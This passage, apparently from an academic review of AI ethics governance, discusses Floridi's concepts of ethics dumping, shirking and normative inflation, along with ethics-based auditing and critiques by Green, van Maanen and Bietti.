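Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. That is a good reason to read Anthropic's proposals closely, but a company can profit from a law that is also good and necessary, as the rival in the hiring example would.

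### Ethics dumping

According to Floridi, the European Commission coined "ethics dumping" in 2013 to describe the export of unethical research practices to countries with weaker rules or enforcement. A standard case is the Golden Rice experiment in China, which Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024) mention in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*. Researchers led by an American university fed genetically modified rice to schoolchildren without plainly telling their parents that it was modified.

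Floridi's definition of ethics dumping also covers importing the results. He compares this to countries that ban farmers from growing genetically modified crops but let shops sell imported ones. In his example, a company takes its face recognition research to a country outside the EU with weak data protection and trains its algorithms on local people's personal data in ways the GDPR would forbid in the EU. It brings the finished algorithms back and sells them without penalty, and perhaps without anyone disapproving.

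Floridi thinks importing the results of unethical research is harder to stop than exporting the research. A research funder can refuse to pay for a study, but a finished algorithm may not show whose faces it was trained on. The example works better if an independent foreign firm trains the algorithm and a European company buys it, because the GDPR can bind a company established in the EU even when it processes data elsewhere.

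A European buyer that imports unethically developed AI but exports nothing fits awkwardly with Floridi's definition of ethics dumping, which joins export and import with "and". Floridi evidently wants to include this case, since he warns that the EU buys much of its AI from the United States and China and so risks "independently" importing systems that developers could not have ethically built at home. It would be clearer to treat the export and the import as separate wrongs.

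The definition also judges research by the standards of the place it comes from. A company in a country with weak privacy law would not be dumping if it trained the same system on its own citizens, though they would be no better off. If a country banned a harmless kind of research for bad reasons, a scientist who moved abroad to do it would technically be dumping.

Floridi suggests that research on self-driving cars in some American states may also be dumping. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required a driver to be in control at all times, but the United States was not bound by it, and several states passed laws allowing automated vehicles. Most of the research therefore happened there, and so did most of the accidents. American companies were never a good example of dumping, because they tested at home and exported nothing. The example is probably even weaker now, because later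 amendments to the convention allow some automated driving.

He proposes remedies for both halves of the definition. For exports, public funders can make ethical conduct a condition of their grants, and he thought the EU was already a leader in this. But private companies do much of the research on digital technology, and they can move it more freely and with less scrutiny. For imports, he proposes certificates that show public and private buyers where a system came from and whether its origins were ethically acceptable. A certifier would need the training records and could not rely on testing the product, because a face recognition system trained without consent may work just as well as one trained with it.

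The EU AI Act may offer a limited precedent. Companies that supply general-purpose AI models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and Recital 106 appears intended to apply this duty wherever the training took place. But recitals guide how a law is interpreted and do not create duties by themselves. Protecting authors' copyright would also do little for the people in Floridi's example, whose complaint is about privacy.

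Bélisle-Pipon and Victor use "ethics dumping" differently, to mean unloading ethical responsibility onto people who are badly placed to bear it. They trace the idea to dumping in trade, in which a large company sells at a loss in a new market to drive out local competitors. In their account, users have to deal with the consequences when a developer builds value judgements into an opaque system, or when a hospital or agency adopts such a system without an ethical evaluation. This kind of dumping doesn't require research to cross a border, and it is closer to what Floridi calls ethics shirking.

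### Ethics shirking

Floridi borrowed "shirking" from finance, where it means doing less work when the return on it is smaller. He credits unpublished work by Josh Cowls, Marie-Thérèse Png and Yung Au with the idea of applying the term to digital ethics. There it means neglecting "ethical work", such as respecting rights or honouring commitments, where people mistakenly expect little return from it.

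Suppose the applicant-ranking company sells its software in two countries. In the first, which has an active regulator and a critical press, it tests the rankings for bias every three months. In the second it never tests them, because its managers assume that testing there matters little. This is shirking rather than dumping, since the company has moved no research abroad. Floridi treats shirking as a special case of double standards. He thinks most double standards come from bias, unfairness or selfishness, whereas shirking comes from a mistake about one's own responsibility.

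The word "mistakenly" creates a difficulty. If the managers have studied the second country and concluded, correctly, that no regulator, journalist or customer there will ever punish them, they have made no mistake about the financial return. They are therefore not shirking, although their conduct is worse than that of managers who never thought about it. Broadening "return" to include the good that testing does for applicants doesn't solve the problem, because managers who understand that good and don't care about it are not mistaken either.

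Floridi probably chose the word because he takes what he calls a Socratic view, that people often behave badly because they misjudge what is good or useful. He expects better information to reduce the five malpractices only "insofar as they are genuinely based on misunderstanding". Managers who knowingly exploit a weak regulator would still be guilty of an ordinary double standard, but his remedy for shirking would not stop them unless it also changed their incentives.

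Facebook's record in Myanmar is a plausible case of ethics shirking. For years the company had very few reviewers who could read Burmese, while hatred of the Rohingya minority spread on its platform. In 2018 it accepted that it had not been doing enough. The neglect damaged the company as well as its victims, so its managers may well have misjudged the return on preventing the harm, even in commercial terms. But outsiders can't easily tell whether they underestimated the danger or gave a small market low priority.

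Bélisle-Pipon and Victor's main example is harder to classify. They report that OpenAI spent about a year developing a watermark to identify text written by ChatGPT, then decided not to introduce it because it feared losing users. Almost 30 per cent of the users it surveyed had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one. Without the watermark, other people have to find their own ways of holding users to account, which is much harder from outside OpenAI. The decision clearly unloads responsibility in Bélisle-Pipon and Victor's sense. But OpenAI may have been right that it would lose users, and it withheld the watermark everywhere rather than in one neglected place, so it is doubtful whether Floridi would call the decision shirking.

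Floridi says that dumping and shirking are both more likely where people are disadvantaged and institutions are weak. He adds that they often follow the divide between rich and poor countries, for which he partly blames colonialism, but also occur within rich countries. He suggests that the gig economy may be a case of shirking, though he does not explain what return its companies have misjudged.

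In Floridi's view, fairness alone will not prevent shirking, because shirking happens when nobody has clearly allocated responsibility. People do less when their part seems distant, diminished, delegated or distributed among many others. A biased ranking of job applicants may result from a supplier's data, the software company's design, an employer's settings and a recruiter's haste. Each can believe that the others are responsible, and perhaps none has done anything very bad.

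Floridi's answer is an ethics of distributed responsibility, which would assign praise, blame and legal liability "where they rightly belong". He cites his 2016 article on "faultless responsibility", which proposed holding everyone who helped cause such an outcome fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. The supplier, the software company, the employer and the recruiter would then all have a reason to check the rankings and to press one another to do so. The default seems harsh on a recruiter who could not have known about the bias, although it allows for exceptions.

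Sharing responsibility among everyone can also leave it unclear who should act. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor find this problem in the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, under which "designers, developers, and deployers" should tell people when an automated system affects them. The document doesn't specify which of them must do so in each case. If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, the software company could reasonably expect the employer to tell a rejected applicant about the ranking, while the employer expects the software company to do it.

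## How the framework has been used, revised and criticised

Authors who take up Floridi's list often keep only part of it, usually the part that their own remedy can treat.

In *From What to How* (2019), Morley, Floridi and colleagues reviewed the tools available for building machine-learning systems ethically. They quoted Floridi's definitions of shopping, bluewashing and shirking to explain why such tools matter. They thought shopping might decline, because the principles that the EU, the OECD and a Beijing research academy issued that spring largely agreed. But they called this consensus fragile, since no law stopped a company from suddenly adopting different principles for its own convenience. They argued that bluewashing and shirking would remain while developers lacked practical guidance, and cited a survey in which 79 per cent of technology workers wanted practical resources to help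 with ethical questions.

A developer who cannot find a usable test for fairness may well settle for a statement about it. A better toolkit would help in that case, but it would not make a company run a test that it already has and prefers not to use.

### Ethics-based auditing

Of Floridi's five risks, Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, keep ethics shopping, bluewashing and lobbying as the three most relevant to their subject. An ethics-based audit is a structured check of an organisation's past or present conduct against a predefined set of principles. It is voluntary and covers conduct the law permits. The auditor, who must be independent of the organisation's normal chain of command, may examine the reasons behind a system's decisions, its source code or its effects on people. The auditor also examines the organisation itself,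 for example whether its bonuses reward the behaviour encouraged in its code of conduct.

Audits work against ethics shopping because a company has to state its principles clearly and publicly, which exposes its practices to more scrutiny. They work against bluewashing because someone outside the company tests its claims. Their effect on bluewashing depends on the auditor being independent and the results being published, since customers would learn nothing from a private report.

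Suppose the applicant-ranking company hires an auditor to check its claim that its rankings are fair. The auditor can ask for rejection rates by age and for the applicants' records, which removes one of the main obstacles to proving bluewashing. The audit would do less to prevent ethics shopping, because a company that had chosen the undemanding Code B could pass an honest audit against it. Mökander and Axente use the EU guidelines as their baseline, but they would let organisations commit to different procedures and make their own trade-offs within the law.

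They acknowledge other limits. A company may withhold information from the auditor or temporarily change how its system behaves, and even when an audit finds a flaw, there may be nobody with the power to make the company fix it. They also accept that auditing can be subject to lobbying. Large technology companies are keen to develop audit methods, and may use their inside knowledge to obtain weaker standards.

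Their answer is partly legal. They want an independent body to authorise auditors, and they suggest fines for companies that publish misleading information about their systems, though a company could still decline the audit. They compare this to European food labelling, which lets a producer sell meat but not label it vegetarian.

### Two restatements

In Brazil, de Oliveira and Ruiz's *Why Talking About Ethics Is Not Enough* (2021) restates all five risks and their remedies for fintech, the use of new technology in financial services. It proposes that young fintech companies form an association and seek a "social license", the continuing approval of customers, regulators and others affected by their business. These people would help to write and update a code of ethics, which should prevent shopping, and to set the criteria for a certificate, which should make bluewashing and dumping harder.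 Accountability to them should expose shirking.

The proposal includes no specific measure against lobbying, although the association would also press governments to change the law. De Oliveira and Ruiz give the example of an American law that stops lenders from collecting data on applicants' gender. Research they cite suggests that this makes credit decisions more discriminatory. If that is right, companies that campaign against the rule are not ethics lobbying in Floridi's sense, because the rule is a bad one. But the association could also use its ethical standing to oppose a law that borrowers need.

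One paraphrase of shirking omits the word "mistakenly" from Floridi's definition. This is arguably an improvement, because the paraphrase also covers managers who correctly believe they won't be punished.

*The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance* (2025) is a Chinese article by Yang and Du, two philosophers at Tongji University in Shanghai. They credit Floridi with inventing the term "ethical washing", although their reference list includes Wagner's 2018 chapter on ethics-washing.

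Their main contribution is to explain why companies fake ethical measures. A company cannot be sure that genuine measures will work, so it may save money by only appearing to adopt them. Consumers and regulators unintentionally encourage this, because they badly want reassurance and find it expensive to check companies' claims. Yang and Du are less careful about categories. They call lobbying one of the most common forms of washing, and give as an example donations by Google, Amazon, Facebook and other companies to nearly half of American senators. A donation can buy influence without any display of ethics, so on its own it is neither bluewashing nor ethics lobbying as Floridi defines them.

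### Floridi's turn to law

In 2019 Floridi still put some hope in self-regulation and better information. In *The End of an Era* (2021) he wrote that the era of self-regulation was over and that law should replace it, "the sooner, the better".

He cited the industry's record as evidence, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, and Google's 2019 council, which he now called "blatantly ill-conceived". Companies had also produced hundreds of codes and manifestos on AI, which left a strong impression of bluewashing. He repeated his 2019 definition of that term but changed his explanation. He now thought that companies had been "reluctant or unable" to solve their ethical problems, and he blamed top-level strategy and deeply rooted attitudes rather than a lack of resources.

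Floridi thought the experiment had clarified some problems and had not been foolish, and he said the EU expert group was not a collaboration to regret. He also still saw a role for "soft ethics", his name for doing more than a morally acceptable law requires, such as paying employees above the legal minimum.

In Syndicate's symposium on his 2023 book, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi still treats soft law, a form of non-binding rule, as a necessary complement to binding law. He adds that researchers need better ways to measure whether soft law works.

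### Normative inflation

Five years after giving up on self-regulation by companies, Floridi made a similar complaint about governments in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*. He argues that when declarations multiply without a matching rise in enforcement, each one has less power to change what people expect and do. He calls this normative inflation, by analogy with money, which buys less when a central bank prints more of it without a matching rise in output.

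Floridi's main examples are the international AI summits. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Summits in Seoul and Paris produced more promises of historic cooperation within about 15 months, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration in early 2026. Floridi accepts that the first declaration on a subject may do good by setting an agenda, and that the second may reinforce it, but he argues that by the tenth or twentieth, people have learned that nothing will follow.

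The dangers raised at summits are real, but people ignore the warnings because they expect nobody to act on them. Audiences tire of hearing every summit called historic, and their distrust may spread to other institutions. Companies join declarations because joining is free and refusing looks bad, then carry on much as before.

Floridi does not apply this to all soft law. "Iterative" soft law leads by stages to binding rules, as decades of non-binding data protection principles led to the GDPR. "Substitutive" soft law takes the place of binding rules. He offers four indicators for telling them apart while a text is still in draft:

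1. a sunset clause, which makes the text expire on a set date, or some mechanism for reviewing it;
2. an explicit statement that the text prepares the way for a binding instrument, with a timeline;
3. specific responsibilities for identifiable actors, rather than general principles for everyone;
4. some duty to monitor or report, however small.

A text with none of these features is almost certainly substitutive. A text with all four may still lead nowhere if political will collapses.

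Floridi finds none of the four in the New Delhi Declaration. Suppose a government that adopted it buys the applicant-ranking software for its civil service, and rejected applicants get no explanation. They could quote the declaration's commitment to human-centred AI, but they could not point to an official who had failed in a duty under it, an upcoming report or review that might expose the problem, or a date by which to expect a law.

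The American companies' accord of September 2026 is somewhat better because it assigns duties to named companies and provides for an external auditor, but it sets no timeline for a law.

The indicators are useful questions, but Floridi probably claims too much when he calls them necessary. The EU guidelines of 2019, one of his examples of soft law that led to legislation, set no date for a binding law. He also counts the OECD's AI principles as arguably iterative, mainly because the OECD already had a system of peer review and the EU had the power to legislate. The institutions behind a text may therefore matter more than its contents. He may also be too hard on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. He says it creates no monitoring mechanism, but it has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation.

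The evidence for inflation is fairly thin. Floridi cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings when nothing happens afterwards, but he does not measure whether any series of declarations lost influence. He also says that inflation gives people an illusion of protection, and his example of a failure in a country with official AI ethics principles is Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system that unlawfully calculated welfare debts. The scheme began several years before Australia published those principles, so they cannot have created that illusion when it started.

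Floridi says his view would be refuted by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. His own account of the history of self-regulation partly supports that possibility. Companies issued hundreds of codes, people stopped believing in them, and the EU passed binding laws, which the loss of faith may have helped bring about. Floridi replies that Europe had a dominant regulator and a well-defined subject when it turned soft data protection rules into law, and that international AI governance mostly lacks both.

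### Strategies and a confession

Floridi sees two causes of normative inflation. Many organisations issue declarations simply to show that they are relevant, without intending to cause inflation. But powerful actors also exploit the confusion on purpose. He now describes shopping, bluewashing and lobbying, all from his earlier list, as strategies that "well-resourced actors" use to keep soft law in the place of binding constraints.

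This differs greatly from treating the malpractices as misunderstandings, but it requires little change to the three definitions, which always described purposeful conduct. Floridi leaves dumping and shirking off the list. Shirking, as he defined it, could hardly be included, since a company cannot adopt a mistake as its strategy. Purpose is also still hard to prove. Floridi points out that a toothless declaration looks the same whether it came from an honest failure to agree or from manipulation.

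Floridi includes himself among those who got self-regulation wrong. He lists several failed attempts at it, among them Facebook's codes of conduct and Google's advisory councils of 2014 and 2019, and says that none really changed behaviour at the top of the companies. In a footnote, he discloses that he was an adviser to or a member of all of them, and ends with "Mea culpa". In 2021 he still believed that the 2014 council, which dealt with the "right to be forgotten" in search results, had achieved some success.

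He also argues that if other experts help to draft principles and draft after draft contains none of the four indicators, they should conclude that the process is a substitute for law and leave. Independent scholars who stay lend it their prestige.

### Confusion or incentives

Before Floridi called the malpractices strategies, critics had said for years that companies acted knowingly. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, argues that technology companies absorb ethics into their existing business goals. He draws on an ethnographic study of Silicon Valley, which found that appearing serious about ethics counted for more than making real changes to a product. Staff responsible for ethics looked for measures that their company was not yet taking but could take, which in practice meant fairly cheap ones.

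Changes that threaten profits fare worse. Green notes that the share prices of Facebook and Twitter fell rapidly after the companies tried to improve privacy and curb disinformation. He also describes how Google fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, after objecting to their paper on the harms of large language models, which were central to its business. He concludes that the weaknesses of tech ethics, such as its vague principles and its focus on individual engineers, might be "features rather than bugs".

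If Green is right, better information will not help much. A manager who learns that protecting privacy lowers the share price has another reason to only pretend to protect it. Green's evidence is mostly individual episodes, and a sudden fall in a share price does not prove that good conduct is unprofitable in the long run, so some managers may still be making the kind of mistake Floridi had in mind. But Google almost certainly knew about the criticisms in Gebru and Mitchell's paper, since its own experts had written them.

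Floridi concedes most of this in his later work. His point that declarations leave companies' incentives unchanged is close to Green's, and legal penalties would change those incentives. But Green traces many harms to monopoly power and to business models that depend on collecting huge amounts of personal data. Floridi acknowledges that a few companies dominate AI and can exploit weak governance, but his remedies concern the governing institutions. He wants them to have a clear mandate, combine different kinds of expertise, and attach credible consequences to their rules. A company could comply with all those rules and keep the business model that Green objects to.

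Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, puts more of the blame on philosophers. He mentions corporate funding and lobbying only in passing, and argues that ethics offers dominant companies little resistance because it focuses on principles and theory. His main example is Floridi and Cowls's unified framework, a new list of principles written in response to the excess of existing lists.

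He wants ethicists to start from a particular practice and ask who does what to whom, and for whose benefit. He cites as a precedent an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s, whose members usually agreed about what to do in specific cases but began to disagree when they discussed the principles behind their decisions. An ethicist applying this approach to the applicant-ranking software would begin with the employer, the recruiter and the rejected applicants, and might never need to define justice.

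In the 2026 paper, Floridi answers van Maanen only in part. He now calls for restraint in writing principles, admits that most of them never influence the technical choices that determine how a system behaves, and asks who gains from weak rules. But he still uses the method van Maanen criticises, working from general concepts towards three design criteria and four indicators without following any one declaration closely enough to find out what officials or companies did with it.

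Van Maanen ends by recommending that ethicists call their work politics instead of ethics, partly because public relations departments would find that label harder to use. This seems optimistic, since a company can sponsor a powerless public consultation about as cheaply as a powerless ethics panel.

His proposal also comes close to what Bietti (2020) warned against in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. She agreed that ethics washing was on the rise, but thought that the backlash had produced "ethics bashing", which trivialises moral philosophy by confusing it with ethics boards and self-regulation. In her view, people who do this mistakenly treat philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour, a rival to political organising, or an academic exercise with no practical use. She defended philosophy as a form of inquiry that helps people judge between competing policies and decide whether self-regulation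 is a good idea.

Van Maanen accepts that a company's use of ethics is different from ethics itself, so his criticism is not simply ethics bashing. Green argues, much as Bietti does, that critics who leave ethics to companies lose arguments they need.

Floridi's revisions address Bietti's concern better than they address the other two. He gave up on self-regulation but not on moral philosophy, and he condemns toothless declarations on moral grounds because they promise vulnerable people protection that they do not provide. His definition of ethics lobbying also supports her case, because whether a law is "good and necessary" is partly a question for moral philosophy.
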